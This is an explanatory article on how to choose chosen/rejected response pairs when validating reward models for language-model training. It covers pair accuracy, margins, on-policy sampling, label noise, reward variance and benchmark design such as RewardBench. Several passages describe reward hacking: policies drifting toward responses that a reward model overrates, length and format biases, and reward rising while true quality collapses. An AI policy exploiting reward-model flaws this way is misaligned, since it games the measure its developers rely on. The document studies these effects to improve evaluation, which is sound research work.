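# Choosing Which Response Pairs to Use When Validating a Reward Model

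## What a validation pair is and what has to be chosen

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to a prompt, ideally giving better responses higher scores. Developers train reward models on judgements of which of two responses is better, then use the scores to improve a language model. Before relying on a reward model, they usually validate it on comparison pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Developers usually report pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing would get about 50%.

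Whoever builds the test has to choose how much the two responses in a pair should differ in quality, and whether each comes from the language model under development, a different model or a person. These choices affect the measured accuracy and can also affect which of two reward models looks better.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The standard method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. In the account that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives of it, every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns this into a formula about scores:

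$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose a reward model scores one response 2 and another 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, that a judge prefers the first response. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

To build the reward model, developers usually add a small final layer that outputs one number to an existing language model. They feed it the two responses of each training pair and adjust its weights to reduce the loss $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the human judge also preferred the first response and 1.31 if the judge preferred the second, so a confident mistake changes the weights more than a correct ranking does.

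The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. This is one reason validation, like training, uses pairs.

A generative reward model, or model judge, is a language model without a scoring layer. It writes an assessment of the responses and ends with a verdict or a rating. Pair accuracy applies to these models too, since one can count how often the verdict matches the label.

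### What the scores are for

The policy is the language model we train with a reward model, or whose outputs we select with one. There are three main ways to apply the reward model's scores to the policy.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats many times, so the policy moves steadily towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. Filtering, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, is a milder form of training. Developers sample perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keep the top scorers and fine-tune the policy to imitate them.

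All three uses are current. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists policy optimization, reranking, filtering and automated evaluation, and adds that developers increasingly use reward models to control agents and test-time computation. The form of the reward model is also changing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has dropped conventional reward models, which output a single number. For tasks that a program cannot easily check, the company uses a generative reward model guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria), with the policy itself as the judge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer, and a rubric-based judge for research reports. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in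 the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but notes that developers often document these practices only partly.

### Pair accuracy is an average over a pair distribution

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a definition that makes the role of the pairs explicit. For a prompt $x$, a reward model $r$, the true quality $g$ and a distribution $D$ over pairs of responses,

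$$\mathrm{acc}_{D}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))=\operatorname{sign}(g(x,y)-g(x,y'))\big\}\Big]$$

Accuracy on a prompt is the fraction of pairs, over many draws from $D$, that the reward model puts in the same order as the true quality does. Accuracy on a set of prompts is the average of these fractions. People tend to leave out $D$ when they quote an accuracy, but a reward model has a separate accuracy for each pair distribution, so "85% accurate" is incomplete without saying which pairs were used.

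One distinction between distributions matters especially. An on-policy pair is a pair whose two responses both came from the policy in question. Any other pair is off-policy, including a pair with one response from the policy and one from elsewhere. (The authors of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a published benchmark, attach the same two terms to whole models, to mark whether the reward model and the policy share a lineage, which is a separate matter.)

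Razin and colleagues measured how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. Their policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model, and they used a trusted reward model as a proxy for true quality. They trained several reward models that differed only in their training pairs. The one trained only on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of on-policy pairs. The one trained only on the policy's own responses ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of on-policy pairs correctly. A developer would therefore have preferred the first model by 13 points when validating on UltraFeedback, but the second by 7 points when validating on-policy. Some of this is expected because each model did better on the kind of pair it was trained on, but reward models from different groups usually differ in their training data too.

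### One prompt, four responses

An invented example shows what a pair distribution consists of. The prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?", and the correct explanation is that starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature. A careful expert grades four responses out of 10.

- Response A, from the policy, explains the starch in three sentences and suggests freezing the loaf. Grade 9.
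- Response B, also from the policy, gives the same explanation at three times the length, with headings, bullet points and some repetition. Grade 8.
- Response C, again from the policy, blames the dry air in the fridge. Grade 4.
- Response D, from an older and smaller model, denies that bread goes stale in the fridge at all. Grade 2.

Four responses make six pairs. The true margin of a pair is the difference in actual quality between its two responses, here the difference in their grades. Suppose we also have two reward models to compare. R1 gives responses A to D scores of 1.0, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.5, and R2 gives them 1.2, 0.7, −0.3 and 0.1.

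| Pair (better response first) | True margin | Sampling | Main difference | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, close | on-policy | length and style | wrong | right |
| A, C | 5, wide | on-policy | correctness | right | right |
| A, D | 7, wide | off-policy | correctness and source | right | right |
| B, C | 4, wide | on-policy | correctness, though B is also longer | right | right |
| B, D | 6, wide | off-policy | correctness, length and source | right | right |
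| C, D | 2, close | off-policy | two different mistakes | right | wrong |

The same two models get different accuracies depending on which pairs are counted. Over all six pairs, R1 and R2 are each right on five, or 83%. On the three on-policy pairs, R2 scores 100% and R1 scores 67%. On the three off-policy pairs, R1 scores 100% and R2 scores 67%. Both score 100% on the four wide pairs and 50% on the two close pairs.

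The A–B pair tests a known weakness of reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they tend to overvalue length, lists and bullet points, unnecessary jargon, and broad statements that touch on many aspects with no concrete content. R1 seems to have the first two biases. The B–C pair would never reveal them, because its longer response is also the better one, and a reward model that only counted words would get it right.

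### What the builder chooses

**True margin.** Pairs with a wide margin in quality are easier to rank than close ones, so the mix of margins affects the score. Builders cannot observe the true margin, so they approximate it with ratings. In Lambert's example, the chosen response is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, for a margin of 3. Many datasets keep only the label and discard the ratings, so nobody can tell close pairs from wide ones. Close pairs also have less reliable labels, because two sensible people could easily disagree about which response is better if, for example, one of them likes bullet points.

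The **response source** is the person or model that wrote the response, along with any special prompt, such as an instruction to insert an error. Builders can easily get wide margins by taking the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected response from a weak one. Lambert reports that the training data of two open language models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, paired chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters with rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. This worked well for training. In a validation set, however, a reward model could score highly just by telling a large model's prose from a small model's, which is no use when every response comes from the same policy.

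**On-policy or off-policy sampling.** During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores what the policy writes. In the training of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an NVIDIA language model, a generative reward model compares every pair of the policy's own responses to each prompt, so all the pairs it judges are on-policy. The generative reward model for *Step 3.5 Flash* instead compares each response with a fixed reference, so the natural validation pair there would be a policy response and a reference.

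On-policy pairs go out of date. The policy changes with each update, so pairs from last week's policy are, strictly speaking, off-policy this week. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the policy moves steadily away from the data on which the reward model was trained, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Where an answer key exists, it is easy to keep the validation data current. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged the correctness of all 25,600 responses in each training run, and could therefore check the reward against the policy's changing answers throughout. Where people have to judge the responses, fresh pairs need new responses and new labels, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls costly and time-consuming. For training reward models,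 it proposes keeping the old pairs and giving more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to write. The same weighting could in principle be used for validation, but it cannot add a kind of response that the old pairs lack.

**Responses per prompt.** K responses to a prompt give K(K−1)/2 possible pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. These pairs are not independent. Each of the four bread responses appears in three of the six pairs, so a reward model that badly misjudged response A could get up to three pairs wrong because of one mistake. Lambert describes the same correlation as a problem in training. InstructGPT's developers ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt for that early OpenAI model, and found that the reward model overfit when they shuffled the resulting pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated. In validation, 600 pairs from 100 prompts carry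 less information than 600 pairs from 600 prompts, and an error bar calculated as if the pairs were independent will usually be too narrow.

### Three questions that call for different pairs

If the question is how accurate a reward model is on a stated population, such as all pairs of responses that the current policy gives to real users' prompts, the right validation set is a random sample of that population. If most pairs in the population are easy, most pairs in the sample should be easy too, and a builder who removes them to make the test harder will underestimate the accuracy.

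Easy pairs add little when the goal is to find out which of several reward models is better. In the bread example, R1 and R2 agree on four of the six pairs, so those four don't help to compare them. A builder could label only A–B and C–D and lose no information about which model is ahead. However, both models score 50% on those two pairs, which is a very poor estimate of the 83% that both achieve on all six. The models are also tied, since each ranks one of the two pairs correctly, so the choice between them depends on which pair matters more.

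*Which reward model will produce the better policy?* The answer depends on how the reward model is used. With best-of-N over the policy's three responses, R1 picks B and R2 picks A, so R2's pick is better by one point. The C–D pair doesn't affect this result, because the policy did not write D. Choosing B over A lowers the grade by one point, while choosing C over A would lower it by five, but ordinary pair accuracy counts each as one error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related criticism for reinforcement learning, where some wrong rankings are harmless or even help the policy improve. In its experiments, versions of accuracy that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, though sometimes still weakly.

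Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that ranks every pair correctly, is always optimal for best-of-N. They also prove that it is not always optimal for reinforcement learning, which depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. For example, a reward model could score D far below the rest and put A, B and C in the right order with almost equal scores. It would get all six pairs right. But if the policy only writes responses like A, B and C, it would receive nearly the same reward whatever it did and learn very slowly. In experiments, a reward model deliberately built with this kind of flaw improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did.

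Similar gaps appear between reward models that nobody designed to fail. In *R-Align* (2026), two model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks of comparison pairs. When each was used to train a policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the actual quality of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges grade responses against written criteria, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. With the stronger judge, ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than verdicts did in all four settings, but gave the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. They attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties, which leaves more groups of responses that the policy can learn from.

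## How the mix of pairs changes the score: calculations

In the bread example, both reward models ranked every wide pair correctly but only half of the close ones. In general, we should expect accuracy to rise gradually as the true margin grows. We can use a simple model of scoring errors to calculate how much the mix of margins can change measured accuracy, and when it can change which of two reward models scores higher.

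### Accuracy at one margin

Suppose a reward model's score for a response equals the response's true quality plus a random error. Two responses differ in quality by the true margin $d$. Their errors also differ, by an amount that follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The reward model ranks the pair correctly unless the errors favour the worse response by more than $d$, so its accuracy at that margin is

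$$a(d)=\Phi(d/s)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With no margin at all the accuracy is 50%. A margin a quarter as large as $s$ gives 60%, a margin equal to $s$ gives 84%, and a margin twice as large gives 98%.

Accuracy on a whole test is the average of these values, weighted by how many pairs have each margin. If $s=1$ and half the pairs have a margin of 0.25 and half have a margin of 2, the expected accuracy is 79%. If nine pairs in ten have the smaller margin, the same reward model's expected accuracy is 64%.

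*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests the effect of margins in a simulation. The experimenters took responses with known true scores and spaced the scores evenly without changing their order, which makes the smallest margin as wide as possible. Learning from the evenly spaced scores gave substantially higher accuracy, especially with little training data, and accuracy improved most on the pairs that had the smallest margins. The new spacing changed the training preferences as well as the test margins, so the result supports the direction of the effect but not the exact curve.

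Treating the error as random is partly realistic. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained independently with identical configurations gave different scores to the same response. Other errors are systematic, such as the bias towards long responses. The formula can treat this bias as noise if length is unrelated to quality in the test. If the better responses tend to be longer, as in the B–C pair, the bias raises the accuracy.

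### Accuracy over random pairs

Most tests contain pairs with a range of margins. Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, and each score has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If we draw two responses at random, the difference in quality is $\sqrt2\,\tau U$ and the difference in errors is $\sqrt2\,\sigma V$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables.

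We only need to consider the case where the first response is better, so $U>0$, because the other case is its mirror image. The reward model gets the pair wrong when $\sigma V<-\tau U$. Now picture $(U,V)$ as a point on a plane. It is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the directions with $U>0$ run from −90° to 90°. The wrong rankings lie between −90° and $-\arctan(\tau/\sigma)$, and the remaining directions give correct ones. Dividing the correct part by the full 180° (or $\pi$ radians) gives

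$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arctan(\tau/\sigma)}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},\qquad \rho=\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between true quality and the reward model's score. (Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use the same normal model but leave the accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically.)

| Spread of true quality, compared with spread of errors | Correlation ρ | Accuracy |
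|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.45 | 65% |
| Equal | 0.71 | 75% |
| Double | 0.89 | 85% |

The errors can be the same size in all three rows, so a test builder could raise the accuracy from 65% to 85% just by collecting responses whose quality varies four times as much.

On-policy responses to a prompt may well vary less in quality than responses collected from strong and weak models. If they vary half as much, a reward model with 75% accuracy on the collected pairs would have about 65% accuracy on the on-policy pairs, even though its scores for individual responses are just as precise. A developer who saw the two numbers might wrongly conclude that the reward model had failed to generalise to the new policy.

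One of the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained shows a similar drop. Half of its training prompts came with on-policy pairs and half with UltraFeedback pairs. It ranked 75.8% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly and 64.0% of on-policy pairs. However, a narrower spread of quality can't fully explain their results, because the reward model trained only with on-policy pairs ranked on-policy pairs slightly more accurately than UltraFeedback pairs. The size of the errors must also depend on where the responses came from.

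The reward model's errors on the two responses in a pair may also be correlated. Two responses from the same policy often resemble each other, and if the reward model overrates both by the same amount, the errors cancel. With a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of the difference between the errors is half what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This would offset a halving of the spread in quality and leave the accuracy at 75%. So we can't predict on-policy accuracy from the spread in quality alone.

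*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) gives a bound that does not assume normal distributions. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. For any loss between 0 and $L$, the average loss on a fixed collection of responses differs from the average on the model's own responses by at most $2L$ times this distance. Razeghi states the result for single responses, but the same argument works if we treat each pair as one item. Since a ranking is either right or wrong, we can drop the factor of 2. If the distance between two pair distributions is 0.1, the accuracies can differ by at most 10 percentage points. But two language models rarely write the same long response word for word, so the distance is usually close to 1 and the bound allows almost any difference.

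### Two reward models that change places

The mix of pairs can change a reward model's score, and it can also change which of two models scores higher if their accuracy depends on the margin in different ways.

Suppose model A makes fine distinctions but has a blind spot. On 90% of pairs its errors are small, with $s=0.5$. On the other 10%, perhaps because they concern a subject it knows nothing about, it guesses. Model B has no blind spot, but its errors are twice as large, with $s=1$. Their accuracies at margin $d$ are

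$$a_A(d)=0.05+0.9\,\Phi(d/0.5),\qquad a_B(d)=\Phi(d)$$

The 0.05 comes from A guessing correctly on half of the blind-spot pairs. On close pairs with $d=0.25$, A leads by 67% to 60%. On wide pairs with $d=2$, B leads by 98% to 95%, because A's accuracy cannot exceed 95%. The two curves cross at a margin of about 1.64.

If a test contains only these two kinds of pair, A's lead is 7.4 points on each close pair and B's is 2.7 points on each wide one. B wins overall if the share of wide pairs is greater than

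$$\frac{7.4}{7.4+2.7}\approx 73\%$$

Therefore two careful builders could test the same two reward models, make no mistakes, and recommend different ones.

When pairs are drawn at random and quality is normally distributed, whether A or B scores higher depends on the standard deviation of the margins. At a standard deviation of 1, A scores 82% and B scores 75%. B scores higher only when the standard deviation exceeds about 3.3, where both score above 90%. Pairing strong models' responses with weak models' responses could easily produce a spread that large, while pairs sampled from one policy may stay well below it.

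A would be better for picking the best of several good responses on familiar subjects, while B would be better if a blind spot could let through a terrible response. Overall accuracy doesn't show which model suits a given use, so reporting accuracy separately for several ranges of margin would be more informative.

### What noisy labels do to the comparison

The calculation above assumes every label is correct, which is least realistic for close pairs. If the labels instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the better response gets the "chosen" label with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-d})$, so 56% of the close pairs and 88% of the wide ones have correct labels.

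A reward model agrees with the label if both are right or if both are wrong. If its true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy is

$$pa+(1-p)(1-a)=\frac12+(2p-1)\left(a-\frac12\right)$$

Noise therefore pulls every accuracy towards 50% and shrinks the gap between two reward models by the factor $2p-1$.

| | Close pairs (margin 0.25) | Wide pairs (margin 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the label is right | 56% | 88% |
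| Accuracy with perfect labels, A and B | 67.2% and 59.9% | 95.0% and 97.7% |
| Factor 2p − 1 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy with noisy labels, A and B | 52.1% and 51.2% | 84.3% and 86.3% |

With noisy labels, A's lead on close pairs almost disappears, while B keeps most of its lead on wide ones. B now overtakes A when about 31% of the pairs are wide, down from 73% with perfect labels. On a test with equal numbers of close and wide pairs, A wins by 81.1% to 78.8% with perfect labels, but B wins by 68.8% to 68.2% with noisy labels, even though the reward models and responses are the same.

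The 31% figure depends on how reliable the annotators are. Doubling the exponent in the formula, which is like having annotators who notice differences half as large, raises the crossover to about 41%. A majority vote of three independent annotators would be right on only 59% of the close pairs and would raise the crossover only to 35%. Getting 90% of the close pairs right would take roughly 100 votes per pair.

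Label noise also increases the number of pairs needed. Suppose the two models make their mistakes independently, and we want the expected gap between A and B to be at least two standard errors. With perfect labels, about 340 close pairs or 380 wide pairs would be enough. With noisy labels, we would need about 22,000 close pairs but only about 650 wide ones.

The main trade-off in choosing margins is that close pairs test fine judgement but have labels that only weakly indicate which response is better, while wide pairs have reliable labels but may miss the differences that matter. A margin in between can be a good compromise. At $d=1$, A's true accuracy is 93% and B's is 84%, and about 500 pairs with noisy labels would be enough to show A's lead. Where a program can check the answers, as in many mathematics problems, the labels can be nearly perfect, so label noise is much less of a reason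 to avoid close pairs.

The factor $2p-1$ also applies only if the annotators' mistakes are independent of the reward model's. If both tend to prefer longer responses, the errors they share are counted as correct. The reward model could then score higher than a more accurate one, and collecting more labels from the same annotators wouldn't correct this.

### Few errors can still do a lot of damage

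Even if we had perfect labels and on-policy pairs, and so knew the accuracy exactly, it might not predict how good the selected responses will be, because accuracy depends only on the number of errors, not on where they occur.

In the normal model above, accuracy predicts best-of-N performance quite well. The selected response's expected gain in quality over a random response is $\rho$ times the expected gain with a perfect reward model. A reward model with 75% accuracy therefore gets 71% of the possible gain, whether N is 10 or 1,000.

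Now suppose the policy writes impressive-looking nonsense once in 1,000 responses. The reward model gives the nonsense its highest score and ranks everything else perfectly. It makes a mistake only if exactly one response in a pair is nonsense, which happens in about 0.2% of pairs, so its accuracy is about 99.8%. But best-of-N selects nonsense whenever at least one of the N responses is nonsense. This happens with probability $1-0.999^N$, which is about 1% for N = 10, 10% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000. At N = 1,000, this reward model is much worse than the one with 75% accuracy.

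A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of a good comparison policy's. Fluri and colleagues (2024) show that low training error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for best-of-N in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure error as the average squared difference $\varepsilon^2$ between the reward model's score and true quality on the policy's own responses. Their upper bound on regret has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other is proportional to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ and grows with N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates.

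Huang and colleagues also prove that regret does grow in this way for some combinations of policy, reward model and true quality, so a better analysis could not remove the second part. The proof uses worst cases in which the errors fall on rare responses, and they say their measure of error may make the bounds conservative. But they saw the same pattern in an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N increased, the share of correct answers rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the selected answers stayed high.

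Squared error is not pair accuracy, however. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the squared error but not the ranking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead use the error rate $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ on pairs of the policy's own responses, which is 1 minus on-policy accuracy if there are no ties. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected response is better than a random response from the policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

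$$\text{regret in win rate}\lesssim N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\text{(a term for good responses that the policy rarely writes)}$$

They also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best that any method can guarantee in this setting. This is a good theoretical reason to validate a reward model with on-policy pairs when it will be used for best-of-N. In the nonsense example, the bound correctly implies that N should stay well below 500, where $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ reaches 1.

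For ordinary reward models the bound is much less useful. An on-policy accuracy of 75% means $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}=0.25$, so the first term reaches 1 at N = 4 and the bound no longer rules anything out. In the normal model, best-of-4 with such a reward model still gets 71% of the possible gain. The bound covers the worst arrangement of errors, while most real errors are probably on close pairs, where they reduce the gain only slightly.

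Win rate also ignores how bad a response is. Suppose the nonsense is dangerous medical advice graded at −1,000, while all other responses get between 0 and 10. Best-of-10 would choose it about 1% of the time, which changes the win rate by about one percentage point but lowers the average grade by about 10. Sriraman and Block show that a small pair error doesn't guarantee a small regret in expected quality. They argue that win rate is often the more natural measure because people usually only compare responses. That seems reasonable for writing style, but not where a few responses could do serious harm.

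Random validation pairs are a poor way to find such rare errors. A test of 1,000 pairs would contain about two that expose the error, and label noise could easily hide them. It would be more efficient to sample many responses to each prompt and check the ones the reward model scores highest.

### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

With reinforcement learning, even a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly if it gives the policy's responses almost equal scores. Razin and colleagues analyse this through reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt:

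$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared score gap over on-policy pairs. Accuracy depends only on the signs of these gaps, and reward variance only on their sizes.

In the bread example, R2 scores the policy's three responses 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3. If the policy generates each equally often, the reward variance is 0.39. A reward model that scored them 0.12, 0.07 and −0.03 would also rank all three pairs correctly, but its variance would be 100 times smaller.

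Policy-gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, make a response more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. When all the rewards are nearly equal, these adjustments are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. A variance 100 times smaller makes the minimum time about 4.6 times longer. The difficult part of the proof is showing that training can't quickly leave the region where the gradient is nearly zero, which they do by showing that the training objective's higher derivatives are also small there.

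They then prove that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others and may rank the others in reverse order. With 100 possible responses there are 4,950 pairs, and the model needs to rank correctly only the 99 that include the good response, an accuracy of 2%. The policy still learns quickly to write the good response, provided it already writes it sometimes. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, because the same model's scores may differ widely across one policy's responses and hardly at all across another's.

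The first of these theorems covers ordinary language models, but the other two assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. All three assume exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. The extreme examples show what is possible, but we need experiments to find out how much reward variance matters in practice.

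In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues compared six reward models by using each to train the same Pythia policy. Five were the models trained on different mixtures of pairs, and the sixth was the deliberately flawed one mentioned earlier. They made the flawed model by taking the gold reward, their stand-in for true quality, and moving its scores closer together without changing their order. On a common scale, its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five.

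After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one deliberately built to be accurate and slow, so we shouldn't take them as evidence that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that the relationship can differ with other reward models.

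The gold reward had a variance of only 0.26, and for the first couple of passes one imperfect reward model improved true quality faster than the gold reward did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and true quality could start to fall. So reward variance mainly affects how fast a policy improves, while accuracy becomes more important as training continues.

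A second experiment used several starting policies and four public reward models, which scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, a published benchmark of comparison pairs. The reward model that increased true quality the most differed from policy to policy. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

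Razin and colleagues report that rescaling the scores did not change the trends in preliminary tests. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the variance 100-fold, but they argue that it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient. For REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, *MMR1* (2025) proves a lower limit on the expected improvement that rises in proportion to a prompt's reward variance. That improvement is in the reward used for training, so the result doesn't guarantee any gain in true quality.

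Reward variance is easy to measure because it requires only a few policy responses per prompt and no human labels. A developer who already collects on-policy pairs for validation could report it alongside accuracy with almost no extra work.

### Accuracy changes as the policy trains

The calculations so far describe a fixed policy, but reinforcement learning changes the policy, so its responses move away from the original pairs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why more of the original data may not solve this problem. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best compromise for the pairs it sees. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, that compromise is generally not the best one for a later policy's pairs. This argument wouldn't apply to a reward model that could represent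 the preferences exactly, although with limited data it could still make errors on unfamiliar responses.

The paper illustrates the drift with a toy problem in which each "response" is a point on a plane and the true reward is known. The reward model, a small neural network, ranked pairs from the starting policy well, but its accuracy on pairs from the current policy fell quickly as training went on. True reward rose and then declined. When the researchers retrained the reward model with the reweighting described earlier, its accuracy recovered, and the policy came close to the optimum after three rounds.

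For language models, the weight of a pair is

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{chosen}})}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to write the chosen response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times as much. These weights can become very large. If the current policy were 5% more likely to produce each token (word or part of a word) in a 200-token response, that response alone would multiply the pair's weight by about 17,000. A few pairs would then dominate the training. To prevent this, the researchers limited the weights in two ways. One was to raise them to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into about 1.01, so the correction they applied was very mild.

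The method improved results on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy. A gold reward model preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% of the time after three rounds of the new method. However, the method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, by using the policy from the previous round as the reference instead of always using the starting policy. In a separate single run, ordinary training reached 59.6%, changing only the reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Much of the gain therefore came from the new reference rather than from reweighting the pairs. The toy problem is better evidence that drift lowers accuracy, because the researchers measured accuracy directly there.

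If accuracy on fresh pairs falls during training, the reward model's errors may have grown, or the policy's responses may have become less varied in quality. In the normal model, doubling the size of the errors lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%, and so does halving the variation in response quality. Only larger errors mean that the reward model has become worse at judging the policy's responses. To tell which has happened, a developer can compare old and new pairs with similar true margins. If accuracy has fallen at the same margin, the errors have grown.

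## How published benchmarks chose their pairs

A benchmark is a public test set that lets many groups compare their reward models. Its builders usually publish how they made the pairs, so we can see which margins and response sources they chose and how those choices affected the scores. Most of the well-known benchmarks date from 2024. Reward models have improved since then, so the 2024 scores below illustrate how the rules for constructing pairs affect scores, not how well the best current models perform.

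### Strong writers against weak writers

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs in four parts, called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues took most of the prompts and responses from existing tests of language models, and either they or the earlier researchers checked the pairs by hand.

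For its Chat category, RewardBench pairs a strong model's response with a weaker model's, or a highly rated response with a poorly rated one, to get a wide gap in quality.

| Group within Chat | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo (win rate 98%) | Alpaca 7B (26%) |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B (93%) | Guanaco 13B (53%) |
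| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B (95%) | Davinci003 (50%) |
| MT Bench Easy | 28 | rated 10 out of 10 | rated 1 |
| MT Bench Medium | 40 | rated 9 | rated 2 to 5 |

The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's responses to those of a fixed reference model. GPT-4 gave the ratings. The checkers who read the MT Bench pairs found that very low ratings often went to gibberish or repetitive text, which a reward model can reject without detecting subtle differences. In the Length group, the two models' responses had almost the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters), so a preference for long responses wouldn't help a reward model much, though a preference for the strong model's other tendencies still would.

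The mathematics pairs have a similar weakness. In each of the 447 pairs, the chosen response is a reference solution written by a person, and the rejected one is an incorrect solution from a fine-tuned GPT-4. The labels are reliable because the rejected solutions are wrong, but a reward model could do well by recognising human style rather than correct mathematics. A reward model that scored machine prose higher could do badly for an equally irrelevant reason. Other researchers have since tested this design by changing the pairs. These pairs also affect the total score a lot, because Lambert and colleagues gave them half the weight in the Reasoning part.

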